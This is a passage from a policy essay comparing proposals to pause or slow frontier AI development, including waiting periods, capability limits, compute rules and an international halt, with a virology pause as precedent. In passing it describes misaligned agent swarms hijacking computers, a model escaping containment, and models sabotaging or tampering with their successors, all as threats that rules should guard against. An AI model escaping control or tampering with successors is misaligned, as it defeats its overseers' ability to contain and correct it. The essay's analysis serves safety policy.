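The example therefore works only if the rule causes no delay. With a year's delay, the limit could be little more than half as high. Even 1% would be an improvement, since a 75% risk over 18 months implies about 2.5% a month per company. The group adds that the early months may be safer, so the maximum could be higher than the average. That is correct only if companies stay well below the maximum early on.

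Assessors could not reliably tell 0.57% from 1% anyway. Suppose three of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. The average is about 1.9%, and the company must stop. Without the most worried assessor, the average drops to 0.3%, and the company can continue. So whoever chooses the assessors would largely decide the outcome. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a government could use a risk limit to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute rule that applies equally to everyone.

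### Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or cyberattacks from models that weak. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. One of his reasons was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that were just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His first step was to place outside evaluators inside companies, which doesn't delay development but makes other promises easier to check.

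In November Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would cover only frontier companies and require them to assess a new model's risks when they began training it or using it internally. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei suggests no values for these thresholds and would let a public agency set them.

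The most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models, except in safety work. An agency could extend the period.

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. By these estimates, even the 14-day wait achieves more than Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay.

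Lifland's figures for the longer wait are based on applying it to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid the wait by making a series of modest upgrades. A regulator could prevent this by adding up the improvements since the last model that completed its wait.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting capability itself, with a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The ceiling would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, including, for the first one, that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text.

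Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers perplexity hard to compare between companies. The measure also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI does not say who would verify compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking its proposed limit.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to particular hazards. GLM-5.3's cyber skills, for instance, emerged only after pretraining. A perplexity threshold might help limit the overall pace of development, but a regulator would still need separate tests for hacking and biology.

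### Halting before a dangerous system exists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the campaign group PauseAI want governments to stop frontier development by treaty before anyone builds a system that people can't control. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence. In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

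Supporters of an early halt think waiting for a dangerous result leaves too little room for error. Westover compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which can go wrong even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. He adds that a company that stops now shows other countries it is serious, whereas a promise to stop later may leave no time to negotiate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as competition with China allowed.

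Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi replies that the objection about China is fairly weak because the US lead is so large. He also says Amodei should state whether he would support a pause that bound everyone.

People who favour a global halt disagree about whether a company or country should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but opposes pressing safety-minded companies and countries to stop regardless of what others do. He thinks this would damage the fallback plan of making AI as safe as possible while the race continues. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi answers that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

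This dispute is mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be and whether governments can cooperate. A failed evaluation might help persuade them, but one model's score is weak evidence for stopping every developer in the world.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: full pause | AI close to automating software engineering | All improvement of frontier models | Temporary | A more flexible rule is ready | US government |
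| AI Futures Project: compute minimums | Same | Computing power for capability research | Ongoing | None; officials adjust the shares as capabilities change | Auditors and government |
| AI Futures Project: age limit | Same | Use of newer models in AI research | About nine months per model | The time passes | Auditors and government |
| AI Futures Project: risk limit | Estimated risk above the cap | Any work that raises the risk too far | Until the risk falls | Assessors' average is below the cap | Government, using outside assessors |
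| Amodei: waiting period | A much more capable model | Its use in building later models | 60 to 90 days, extendable | The time passes without an extension | Public agency |
| Amodei: blocking power | Threshold passed without matching safeguards | Training, internal use or release | Open-ended | Safeguards catch up | Regulator |
| OpenAI: evolving limit | Each capability threshold | Progress past that threshold | Open-ended | Adequate safeguards, starting with monitoring | Unspecified |
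| IFP: reallocation | Threshold for a risky research activity | That activity | Unspecified | Unspecified | Government incentives |
| MIRI and PauseAI: international halt | None; begins as soon as possible | Development of the most powerful AI | Probably years | People know how to build it safely | States, through a treaty |

The AI Futures Project defines its trigger as the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict measures should start sooner, but all favour trying milder ones immediately, since a government that waits for agreement on the trigger may act too late.

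### Too weak, or too burdensome?

thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they have teeth. He thinks a determined company could game any required risk report. He also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to the September plan. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but those supervisors have influence because serious government penalties stand behind them. The power to block models, which Amodei added in November, meets much of this objection if Congress grants it. So far the companies have only signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

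Other critics doubt the plan's substance or sincerity. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, who considers the waiting periods too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent.

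VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb its fixed costs and makers of small, specialised models can't. He had already attacked the idea of approving models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and warning that China would win.

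Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, which addresses much of the complaint about cost. The complaint about queues applies to any rule that stops work until an official approves it. A waiting period largely avoids queues because it expires unless the agency acts. But it can expire before anyone understands the model, so the agency needs enough staff to know when to extend it.

IFP offers five criteria for choosing policies in the near term. A measure should:

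- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible
- be cheap, or useful for other reasons, if the danger proves unlikely
- avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies and countries
- avoid creating regulatory machinery that people are likely to misuse.

The first two criteria resemble the legal requirement of necessity, and the third resembles balance. IFP wrote them for preparatory steps, but they also help compare the main proposals. An age limit does well on the first three, because customers can use new models immediately and the rule matters little if AI research doesn't accelerate. A full pause also leaves existing services alone, but it halts harmless improvements along with dangerous ones. A risk limit targets serious harm most directly and is the easiest to misuse. Any American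 rule may fail the fourth criterion if other countries ignore it, which is the best argument for an international agreement.

### How a research pause ended in virology

The US government has already paused research because of what the work might produce. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better able to spread through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily.

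The pause was narrow. Scientists could keep studying and testing natural strains unless they expected the work to make a virus more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, later exempted 10 of them. Some of the exempt work concerned animal models of MERS, which researchers needed to develop treatments. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue.

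The pause was to last until the government had adopted a new policy on such research. An advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, but funding did not resume until December 2017, when the health department introduced a system for reviewing each proposal. The pause lasted 38 months, including 19 after the board made its recommendations.

By then, officials had replaced a general stop with case-by-case review, but nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. Case-by-case review is probably the most a regulator could expect after an AI pause too. It did not settle the argument, and in 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy.

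The virology pause's exemptions are worth copying, because they let useful work continue when officials realised that the original scope was too broad. Its open-ended condition is not worth copying, because a three-year delay was tolerable for about a dozen virology projects but would be several times the American lead in AI. An AI pause needs an expiry date as well as a condition, so that officials have to justify each extension. It would also be harder to enforce, because the government stopped the virology experiments by withholding its own money, and frontier AI companies don't depend on research grants.

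### Strong cyber ability

An evaluation might find that a model can break into well-defended systems without human help, as OpenAI's tests of Astra did. Such a model might attack other systems during training, or people might steal or misuse it.

Isolating the dangerous model and restricting who can use it reduce the danger directly. A ban on further training is a poor fit because the model already exists. Age limits and waiting periods are also unsuitable because they would keep the model out of AI research but let it train with internet access. Compute minimums could increase misuse by directing more computing power to customers when the release safeguards were weak.

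The least restrictive measure that could work is for the developer to give the model tools only in offline, monitored environments and to release its cyber abilities to defenders before the public. Work that meets the security standard can continue, as it did at OpenAI in August.

A wider halt becomes necessary if the developer can't contain its models. An escape would show this, as would an outside team finding a practical way out. The halt should cover all training and testing with tools for models of similar ability, even if only one has escaped, because they share the same faulty environment.

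Before work resumes, outside testers should spend a fixed period trying to break out of containment, and the developer should show that it can quickly stop a staged escape. Detecting an escape is not enough, as the September escape at OpenAI showed.

On balance, a halt of a few weeks is easy to justify, because a developer can repair its own systems in that time and defenders can keep using existing models. A hold on public release can last longer, but it loses most of its value once others have the same capability.

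### Help with biological weapons

If a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, filters, refusals and limits on access are suitable because they block the model's help before it reaches the novice. Cutting the training cluster off from the internet would do little to prevent the harm, which would happen in somebody else's laboratory.

The least restrictive measure is to release the model with strong biological filters, give vetted scientists fuller access, and keep the weights private. After strengthening the safeguards, the developer should test the model again, as Amazon did. If outside experts can still get past the filters, the developer should hold back the release until they can't. A pause in training adds nothing at this stage, unless the next model is likely to be much too dangerous for the filters to handle.

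A model that could replace expert researchers or strengthen a state's weapons programme is a harder case. A state might steal the weights and remove the safeguards. A pause that lasted until security could prevent this might never end.

The gain-of-function pause suggests a narrower alternative. A developer could stop training models on the few tasks that teach them to make pathogens more harmful or transmissible, and continue with protein design and other medical work. It could also leave hazardous data out of training. A state that stole the model could try to restore the missing abilities, as researchers partly did with Evo 2, so this measure would only slow it down.

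On balance, these narrow measures are better than a general pause because the evidence of uplift is still mixed and a general pause would delay medical research. Publishing the weights deserves much more caution because nobody can undo it. A long hold on open release could be proportionate even when a long pause in training is not, though it would protect people for only a few months if other developers published equivalent models.

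### Automated AI research

Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes more from trends than from any single test. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attribute much of this speedup to help from AI. But IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. A rule for this danger should therefore do little harm if the acceleration turns out to be small.

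If evaluations find that a model can write its successor's code, a suitable pause is a waiting period before the developer uses it for that work. This gives evaluators time to look for signs of sabotage, and the developer can sell the model in the meantime. A release hold is unsuitable because the developer could still use the model to build the next one.

Monitoring by embedded evaluators is milder, and it may be enough while people still understand and check the work. Leicht doubts it would still be enough if AI systems built new generations rapidly, because the evaluators might no longer be able to follow what was happening. The least restrictive measure that could work at that point is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, enforced by evaluators inside the company. They would have to decide which tasks count as AI research and check that companies didn't use the exemption for safety work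 to improve their models.

If the evaluators couldn't explain an important part of how a model behaved, the agency could extend the wait towards the AI Futures Project's nine months. A cap on research computing power would go further, because it would also slow experiments that people design and run themselves. A full halt would be necessary only if companies had already lost track of what their models were doing. If companies caught one model tampering with its successor, they should withdraw the tampering model first.

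A wait would somewhat delay both new medicines and new dangers, but customers would lose nothing they already had. Whether a long wait is justified depends mostly on other countries. It is harder to defend if foreign developers carry on, and in Gan's model an age limit can make the world less safe when a rival keeps racing, so the agency should review the length of the wait as rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could gain at most about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or possibly decades.
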